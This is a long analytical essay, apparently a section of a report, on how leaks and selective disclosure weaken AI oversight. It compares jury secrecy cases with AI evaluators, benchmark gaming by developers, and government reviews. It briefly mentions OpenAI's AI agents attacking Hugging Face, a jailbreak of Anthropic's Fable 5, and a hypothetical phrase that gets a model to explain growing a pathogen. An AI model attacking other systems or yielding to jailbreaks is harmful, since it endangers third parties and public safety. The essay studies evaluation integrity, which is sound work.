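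The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tanner v. United States* (1987) shows how much misconduct this can leave unexamined. After a fraud trial, a juror told the defence that the jury had been "on one big party". He said seven jurors drank at lunch, he and three others regularly smoked marijuana, two took cocaine, and some slept through the afternoons. The justices held, five to four, that the trial court didn't have to hear jurors testify about any of this. They reasoned that alcohol and drugs were not an outside influence, and that losing parties would harass jurors if such testimony could overturn verdicts.

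The majority pointed to other safeguards. Lawyers can question potential jurors before the trial, people in the courtroom can watch them during it, jurors can report each other before the verdict, and witnesses other than jurors can give evidence afterwards. These safeguards had worked badly in this case. A defence lawyer had told the judge that jurors were taking long naps. The judge asked the lawyers to alert him if they saw it again but said he wasn't going to sit and watch, and nobody raised it again. Grant (2022) criticises the decision for relying on the fear that the jury system couldn't survive an inquiry into its methods.

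However, the juror also said that none of the people he drank with had been drunk and that his own reasoning had suffered only once, which makes his account less damning. If the justices had ordered a hearing, many other convicted defendants would have had a reason to send investigators to their jurors' homes.

Thirty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Pena-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). After a trial for sexual assault, two jurors stayed behind to tell the defence lawyer that a third juror, a former law enforcement officer, had said he thought the defendant was guilty "because he's Mexican". The Colorado courts refused to consider the evidence. The justices ruled by five to three that a court must be able to consider such evidence when a juror has clearly relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict.

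They thought the usual safeguards were weaker against racism, partly because jurors find it hard to call a colleague a bigot. This is a sensible reason for an exception, but it applies to other misconduct too, since a juror may find it just as hard to accuse someone of taking a bribe.

Rules against exposing deliberations can conceal a leak. In the Ford case, the trial judge, Abel Limas, refused to let Ford question the jurors or use their sworn statements, and ruled that Ford had to pay. Ford got its evidence heard only because the state's highest court overruled him in 2009, citing existing signs of outside influence. Limas later went to prison for taking bribes from lawyers, although the court did not find that anyone had bribed him in this case.

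English law restricts what jurors can disclose more than American law does, but it gives them more freedom to report misconduct. The Feeding Our Future juror who described his jury's reasoning to MPR News broke no American rule, but an English juror who gave the same interview would probably have committed an offence. English jurors may tell the judge about misconduct during the trial, and afterwards they may tell the police or certain court officials if they reasonably believe the misconduct was an offence or could be grounds for an appeal. A permanent oversight body could likewise forbid members to disclose deliberations to outsiders, but name a person to whom they can report each other's misconduct.

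### How often juries leak

Nobody knows how often jurors tell the parties what is happening in the jury room. In *Pena-Rodriguez*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that neither history nor common experience suggested that misconduct like that in *Tanner* was widespread, but it gave no figures and wasn't discussing leaks.

The known cases are a poor guide to leaks in general because they came to light when somebody chose to speak. Juror 52 called the police, and Sewart told her solicitor. Sewart had already been acquitted, so she had less to gain from staying quiet than a defendant still awaiting a verdict. Courts are probably least likely to discover leaks to people who could use them.

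English law also makes leaks harder to study. Researchers can ask former jurors whether anyone approached them, but the law bars questions about what jurors said in the jury room and has no exception for academic research. Leaks would be hard to count even with an anonymous survey, since the jurors who had leaked would have the most reason to lie.

### Jurors and permanent experts

Jury deliberations usually last only days, so a court can ask jurors to give up their phones or sleep in a hotel. Staff at an AI evaluator may work on one model for weeks and begin the next soon afterwards, and few specialists would accept a job with those restrictions. A court can also replace a jury that leaks with other members of the public, but an evaluator that suspects its only expert on biological weapons of leaking may have no replacement.

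Jurors can have conflicts of interest too. *Tanner* mentions an earlier case in which a juror had applied for a job with the district attorney's office during the trial. This conflict was unusual enough to reach the Supreme Court, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors often expected to work for audit firms later.

Permanent bodies have one clear advantage over juries, because they can explain and record their decisions. Criminal juries generally give verdicts without reasons, so a court that won't question the jurors has little else to examine. An expert panel can keep minutes and have someone independent check them afterwards, though the minutes could also leak.

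A permanent body also needs such checks more than a jury does. The jurors in *Tanner* served for one trial, so any harm they did was limited to that case. An evaluator who secretly favours a developer can do so every time the developer releases a model, and colleagues who never discuss their deliberations with anyone else may take years to notice.

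## What AI evaluators reveal about their tests

An AI evaluator usually has to bring its test questions to the developer, which controls the model, often runs it on its own servers and sometimes pays for the test. The developer can therefore learn a lot about a test even if nobody leaks anything.

### Raising the score without improving the model

Suppose a model refuses 70% of dangerous requests, and an evaluator tests it on 100. The developer has seen 50 of these and trains the model to refuse them. The model then refuses all 50 and about 35 of the others, so its score rises from 70 to 85. The training may carry over a little to requests outside the test, but those will still succeed almost as often as before.

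A developer can do something similar without seeing the questions, by training on tasks of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of reasoning tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of puzzle games. In July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30% on it, compared with 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Anthropic's older Fable 5. This could be because Anthropic trained Opus 5 for the ARC-AGI-3 format, or because the private games test different skills.

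A developer can sometimes game a test just by knowing how the evaluator scores it. If the evaluator judges a safety filter only by the share of dangerous requests it catches, the developer can set the filter to block almost everything. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this kind of problem with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening.

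Finally, a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the best score. This works even if the versions are identical, because every score is partly luck. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the higher of two identical models' scores will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high.

### The mathematics problems that OpenAI owned

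In the two best-documented cases, the evaluator deliberately gave developers access to test questions, so neither case is a leak. Both still help show how much a developer can gain from having the questions, because it can use them in the same ways however it got them. They don't show how often evaluators leak.

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

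Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's December announcement of its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. By then OpenAI already had many of the problems and solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

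Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. In the reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI called this a "verbal agreement". OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3 at all, and it had little time to do so before the announcement. There is no evidence that it broke its promise. But a verbal agreement would be hard for Epoch AI to check or enforce, and a developer that promised only not to train on the problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model.

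The 50 problems with secret solutions offer some protection, because a model trained on the other 250 solutions should do worse on them. But 50 problems are too few to detect a small difference. If a model could solve 25% of each set without cheating, its two scores would often differ by several percentage points by chance, so only a gap of more than about 13 points would be good evidence of cheating. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50, since it has the questions. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it published the terms, which was after o3 had set its record.

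Later results show that a developer can do well on the problems without owning them. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 88% of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to reports cited in Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Benchmark Without the Model*. That makes o3's record more believable, but it doesn't show how much of the 2024 score was due to access.

### Questions sent to the developer's servers

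Even an evaluator that refuses to sign a contract like Epoch AI's can reveal its questions to a developer by testing the developer's model. Most evaluators reach commercial models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The questions arrive on the developer's servers, where the developer can record them.

ARC Prize divides its secret tasks into two sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the sets for ARC-AGI-2: 120 "semi-private" tasks, which have already been sent to commercial APIs, and 120 fully private tasks for the final scoring of a competition. Before testing a company's model on the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to store the questions, a policy known as zero data retention. It also keeps web search off, since a model that looked up a question could reveal it to other websites.

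Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot confirm that a developer is keeping such a promise. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes it as somewhat unlikely that companies extract test questions from their logs. ARC Prize can remove a cheating company's results and ban it from future tests, but only if it notices the cheating. The threat of these penalties should discourage a company that depends on its reputation.

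ARC Prize tries to detect leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if scores on the semi-private tasks catch up, those tasks may have become known too. This check stops working when models get nearly everything right. In November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap. ARC Prize's other defence is to release a new version of the test about once a year, which doesn't depend on detecting leaks.

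Anthropic released Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that customers who normally had zero data retention could keep it only on older models. In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its secret questions on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. ARC Prize's results page now lists scores for Fable 5 on the first two ARC-AGI tests, so the two sides evidently found a way to run them.

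Anthropic dropped its data retention rule at the beginning of September, when it released Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic had spoken to more than 100 business customers, many of whom found the models hard to use if Anthropic stored their data. Anthropic said it had wanted the records to detect misuse and had never trained on business customers' data without permission. It is now moving to a system that keeps the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Evaluators could benefit from this system too, but paying customers got the rule changed. When an evaluator refuses to test a model, the developer loses some publicity rather than the revenue it would lose if a bank refused to use it.

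It is hard to say how much private questions help in practice. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 tests of language models and found that 29 were "saturated", meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. It concluded that keeping test questions private had little effect on saturation. But only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to show much either way. Even if privacy made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four was saturated, given that about half of all the tests were. A test can also become saturated because models have become good enough to answer its questions without having seen them beforehand, which secrecy isn't meant to prevent.

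### Drafts that the developer reads first

An evaluator may also show its report to the developer before publishing it. The developer can then correct mistakes and ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets. The developer may also see which tasks its model failed, how the evaluator scored them and what the evaluator found suspicious, in more detail than the public will.

METR let OpenAI review one of its reports in this way. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the redactions had no effect on the report's conclusions or tone. He thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. His account addresses the concern that OpenAI softened the report, but not the concern about what OpenAI learned from it. A review after the test can't change the model's score, but it could help the developer prepare its next model if the evaluator reuses the tasks.

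### Meta's 27 private models

The second documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking that developers and journalists follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased models there and had been free to publish only the best one's score. It counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the site between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories.

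*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of what a developer could gain from multiple entries on LMArena. Researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the identical models' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the margin of error.

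The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions; in another, they report about 100 points from testing only 10. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It found in its own analysis that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

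These estimates partly measure different things. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests is about what luck alone would produce if it typically moved each score by 5 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores that typically vary by about 27 points, which is plausible only if voters prefer some versions to others. New votes remove the part of the gain that is due to luck, but a version that voters prefer will keep its lead. LMArena considers that lead a good thing because the site has helped the developer find its best model. Users benefit if Arena's voters want the same things as everyone else, but if voters favour long or flattering answers, the developer will have picked the version that best fits those tastes.

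Private testing also gave developers more of the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions of a model instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate training experiment, they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. This increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, but did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about scores on the site itself. Even so, the experiment is a clear example of how a developer can raise a test score by training on similar questions.

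Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, and that its policy on such tests had been public since March 2024. It denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for.

Arena has kept private testing but changed some of the rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results and conversations privately. If a developer releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules address scores inflated by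 luck and releases that differ from the tested model, but a developer can still choose the version Arena's voters like best.

### What each side has to hide

Bucknall and colleagues describe a *privacy problem* as a situation in which one side needs to know something that the other wants to hide. If this happens in both directions, they call it a *mutual privacy problem*. In a typical test of a commercial model, the two sides' interests look like this:

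| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights, design, training data and safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting what it learns |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and scoring | The exact version of the model, a version without safeguards, and information about its training data and inner workings |

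The simplest way to check that an evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits is to watch what it does. Anyone watching will see the questions, even though the developer doesn't need them.

Some of these conflicts are easier to solve than others. For example, a developer could give each version of its model an arbitrary number so that an evaluator can tell whether the public is getting the version it tested. The number would reveal nothing about how the model works, but the evaluator would still need a way to check that the developer was numbering versions honestly.

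For the harder conflicts, one of three approaches Bucknall and colleagues discuss is a neutral intermediary that watches the whole test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary, which could itself leak information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a related body that would assign accredited auditors to developers. That would stop developers from choosing their own auditors, but an auditor who tested the model through the developer's API would still reveal the questions.

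Cryptography might also help. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a developer could prove that a particular model had produced certain results without showing anyone the model's weights. But the methods that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the developer and assume it can see the whole test. The researchers knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that an API's operator isn't recording an evaluator's questions.

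The third approach uses a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer chip that can run a program without letting the computer's owner see inside it. The developer would put in the model, the evaluator would put in the questions, and only the results would come out. Researchers have demonstrated this on a small scale, but the evaluator had to learn the model's design, and the demonstration covered only a fixed list of questions. An expert who looks for weaknesses by trying one idea after another needs much more freedom.

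Even a perfect technical solution would need the developer's cooperation. Most outside tests, including those by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the tests. The EU's AI Office can order a provider not to log the Office's tests, but it too would need a way to confirm that the provider had obeyed.

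Evaluators' rules also tend to protect developers' secrets most strictly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that confirming they *don't* have access to something can also reveal information. Analysts could learn from a Fed official's denials in the same way.

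METR gives more of its staff access to its own tasks and methods than to developers' secrets, and it eventually publishes much of its own work. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, it labels the tasks in one of its collections by how exposed they are, from tasks that only METR has seen to tasks whose solutions are public. Sharing tasks more widely than secrets makes sense, because staff need to improve each other's tests and a developer whose secrets leaked might stop cooperating. But it also means that more people could take the tasks with them to a job at a developer.

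### Reasons to tell developers more

Secrecy can protect a test, but it can also hide the test's faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the whole set was therefore faulty. OpenAI could find these errors because it had access to the problems and their checks. But access had also spoiled the test, because OpenAI found that models had learned solutions from their training data.

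Developers can also point out problems with how an evaluator runs a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that ARC Prize had underestimated GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's kept it. ARC Prize answered that using the same setup for every company made the comparison fair.

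Both arguments are reasonable. A test that removes a model's access to its earlier reasoning may miss what the model can do in ordinary use, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to detect dangerous abilities. But a developer has little reason to report settings that make its model look better than it is. ARC Prize now reports results from its standard setup separately from results with a developer's features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score with the standard setup as 62.7%. The foundation's main results page lists 99.95%, presumably with OpenAI's features.

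A developer's knowledge of its own model can also help an evaluator find more dangers. After METR, then part of ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote this, accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but would rather developers give evaluators more access and information than have evaluators reveal their methods. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but their results would be more independent.

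The case for sharing is strongest when a test has found a real danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers a phrase that makes a released model explain how to grow a pathogen. If the evaluator keeps the phrase secret to test the next model, other people may find and use it in the meantime. The evaluator should tell the developer at once and accept that the phrase is no longer a fair test. It can then try new phrases that exploit the same weakness, to find out whether the developer has fixed the problem or only blocked the original phrase.

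## Advance knowledge of board and government decisions about AI

No court case, official inquiry or news report appears to have documented an AI oversight body's confidential decision leaking to the developer it concerned. This is only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen. The American audit regulator learned of its own leak because a partner at KPMG became suspicious. AI oversight bodies are also younger and have made far fewer decisions worth leaking.

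The public record shows that governments have lawfully told some developers about plans they kept from everyone else. It also shows personal ties that gave people an opportunity to pass on secrets, although nothing suggests that they did. OpenAI's board in November 2023 and the US government in June 2026 each gave a developer's leaders little or no warning of a decision.

### The OpenAI board's secret vote

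In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president and chair of the board) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

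Four votes out of six was the smallest possible majority, so Altman could have saved his job by changing one director's mind. Toner told the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the four directors expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he suspected the plan. They therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers. She also said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had lied to other directors to try to push her out.

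Sutskever gave a similar account in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct and sent it to the three outside directors in a self-deleting email. He didn't send it to the whole board because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

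The board kept its decision to dismiss Altman secret until the announcement, and efforts to counter it came afterwards. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had heard only shortly before the public did, and it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

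Secrecy allowed the board to complete the vote but left it badly prepared for what followed. The directors couldn't ask the staff for their views or explain their reasons to Microsoft in advance. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board also had little chance to test its evidence. Much of the memo relied on material from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved.

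OpenAI's later leadership gave a different account of the dismissal. The company hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it and published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had the right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it. The summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and criticises the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman said he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection.

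OpenAI has not published the full review, and the directors who oversaw it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. But Sutskever also testified that the process of removing Altman was rushed, so the criticism of it is hard to dismiss. It is harder to say whether the board could have completed a slower process. Altman's quick return shows that he had enough support to defeat the board, but not that he would have used it to block a fair inquiry.

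Unlike many oversight decisions, the vote also depended on people outside the boardroom. A regulator's fine stands even if the company's employees are furious about it, but OpenAI's directors needed the employees to keep working under a new chief executive. Keeping the plan secret until the vote could therefore only postpone the dispute over it.

### A testing framework that some developers have read

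The White House reportedly gave some AI companies advance notice of its voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. On 19 May 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which cites The Information. President Trump signed the order two weeks later. The same office then reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Data Privacy and Security Insider says the three companies jointly submitted edits.

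On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with a group of invited companies. Meta, Nvidia and the three companies that had edited the draft attended, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Fortune (2026) also lists Microsoft and some smaller companies.

This was lawful selective disclosure. The officials chose to share the information, so they know what the companies know and can allow for it.

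Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefing. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several parts of the administration will review a model for up to 30 days before its release. Reviewers will keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

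One reported term would limit employees' access to a model during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the limit would make it harder for a developer to alter a model after learning what the reviewers were looking at, though that may not be its purpose. Because of the June order, Axios also expected rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Those rules would mainly protect developers' secrets from the government and would do less to keep developers from learning the government's plans.

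A company that knows these terms can plan its releases around a 30-day review. A company that edited the draft may also have removed terms it disliked. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it. Nolan found that some makers of open models, which anyone can download, feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". However, the framework excludes open models, so their makers avoid the delay, which could help them catch up.

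In September, more than two dozen organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signatories argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful developers. Stan (2026) makes the same argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

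Officials have said little in reply. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), one official said that the companies understand what the framework requires, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." The complaints came largely on behalf of companies that did not attend the briefing, though the official may be right about those that did.

The government gave a fuller answer in court papers. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government said unauthorised disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The framework takes up seven of those pages. Another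 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government said it had derived those names from confidential customer lists.

The government can reasonably protect the customer lists and the benchmarks it uses to decide which models the framework covers. The order classifies the benchmarking. But Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the order doesn't call for the framework to be classified, and that officials have already shown it to private companies. Those companies have the most to gain from gaming the review. The government may be more worried about foreign intelligence services than about developers. If so, it could publish the parts of the framework that tell a company how to take part and withhold the rest.

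### Developers' access to the drafting of the EU code

The European Union drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI much more openly, but developers still had better access than others. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers of these models can show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts. Developers were also invited to separate workshops with the experts.

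In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the workshops gave large technology companies a privileged position and helped them weaken the code. They said civil society groups had to rely mainly on large online meetings and written comments.

The Commission explained that the developers were the code's main addressees, and promised to give the other participants minutes of the workshops. The AI Act partly supports this distinction between developers and other participants. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up a code, and gives civil society, academics and other groups a supporting role.

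This too was lawful selective access, and it probably gave the developers more influence than advance knowledge would have. Everyone could read the drafts, so a developer stood to gain little from hearing about a rule a few weeks early and much more from talking directly to the people who could still change it. Minutes let a critic answer the developers' arguments, but only after the experts have heard them. In the United States, companies that weren't invited had neither a draft nor minutes.

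### Former employers and a marriage

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In August, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask for the specific reasons (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

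Nothing in these accounts suggests that Burns leaked anything. His appointment created an opportunity for leaks, because a former employee may still have friends at a developer and may hope to go back. But the same is true of many people who know enough to run such a centre. CAISI could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic and still used his expertise on every other company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

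People also move from oversight bodies towards the companies. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was CAISI's head of AI safety when Transformer described the centre in July 2026. By September he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. There is no sign that he gave OpenAI any of CAISI's confidential information. But even people who abide by a confidentiality agreement can still be influenced by what they know about a government's tests when they advise a company.

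Christiano is also married to one of the lead outside investigators of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The investigator worked on the case for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, which published its findings on 26 August. Curi reports that METR responded to critics of this connection by saying that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers.

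On that account, the investigator was not married to a director of OpenAI's foundation while investigating OpenAI. METR didn't say in its reply when OpenAI first approached Christiano. If they were already discussing the job in August, the investigator might have had a conflict of interest, and critics could fairly ask whether it affected the findings. That would not be a leak unless somebody also gave OpenAI confidential information about the investigation, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

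Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told her that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to testing models. Both points seem right, and they mean that excluding everyone with a connection would make it harder to find qualified testers. But a past employer or a spouse's job is usually easy to disclose, while a job application in progress is easier to hide. In the KPMG case, an inspector who was looking for a job passed on the lists.

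The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at CAISSI, CAISI's successor, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former government officials who described the arrangement did not allege any leak to a developer. But it creates a different kind of opportunity for leaks, because White House officials also negotiate with developers and an informal conversation leaves no record of who knew about a test. If a test plan did reach a company, investigators would have trouble identifying who could have leaked it.

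### Ninety minutes' notice for Anthropic

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way round the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On Friday evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5.

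The two sides disagree about almost everything that happened in the final hours. Most of the people who described those hours did so anonymously, in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
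| Before the release | They had made it clear that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order | The company had announced the release date to the government several times, and nobody objected |
| Friday's talks | They spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m. and demanded the withdrawal of both models within 90 minutes |
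| Reaching the chief executive, Dario Amodei | The company said that he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| The request to fix the fault | Anthropic brushed it off | Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and the first call included no details |
| The jailbreak | It gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities | It found minor flaws that other public models could also find |

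David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the administration's version under his own name. He said that the government reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused to act (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. So even if the first call came at 1 p.m., the company had more than four hours' warning, and the 90-minute deadline in the earlier demand had passed almost three hours before the order arrived. If the officials are right about the morning, it had longer. But the warning was of limited use if the company didn't know what it had done wrong. Anthropic says that the order gave no specific details either, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

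The government may have had reasons that it didn't share. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. If these reports are right, Anthropic could have fixed the jailbreak completely and still faced an order.

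Many people could have warned Anthropic. Transformer names seven officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department who took part in the early discussions of Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who thought that the Treasury had become too involved. At the European Central Bank, leaks were more frequent when policymakers were likely to disagree. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also knew on Thursday that senior officials were worried. However, a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable's export as a threat.

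The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Given the lack of notice and with no effective way to check its users' nationality, the company switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, after letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again.

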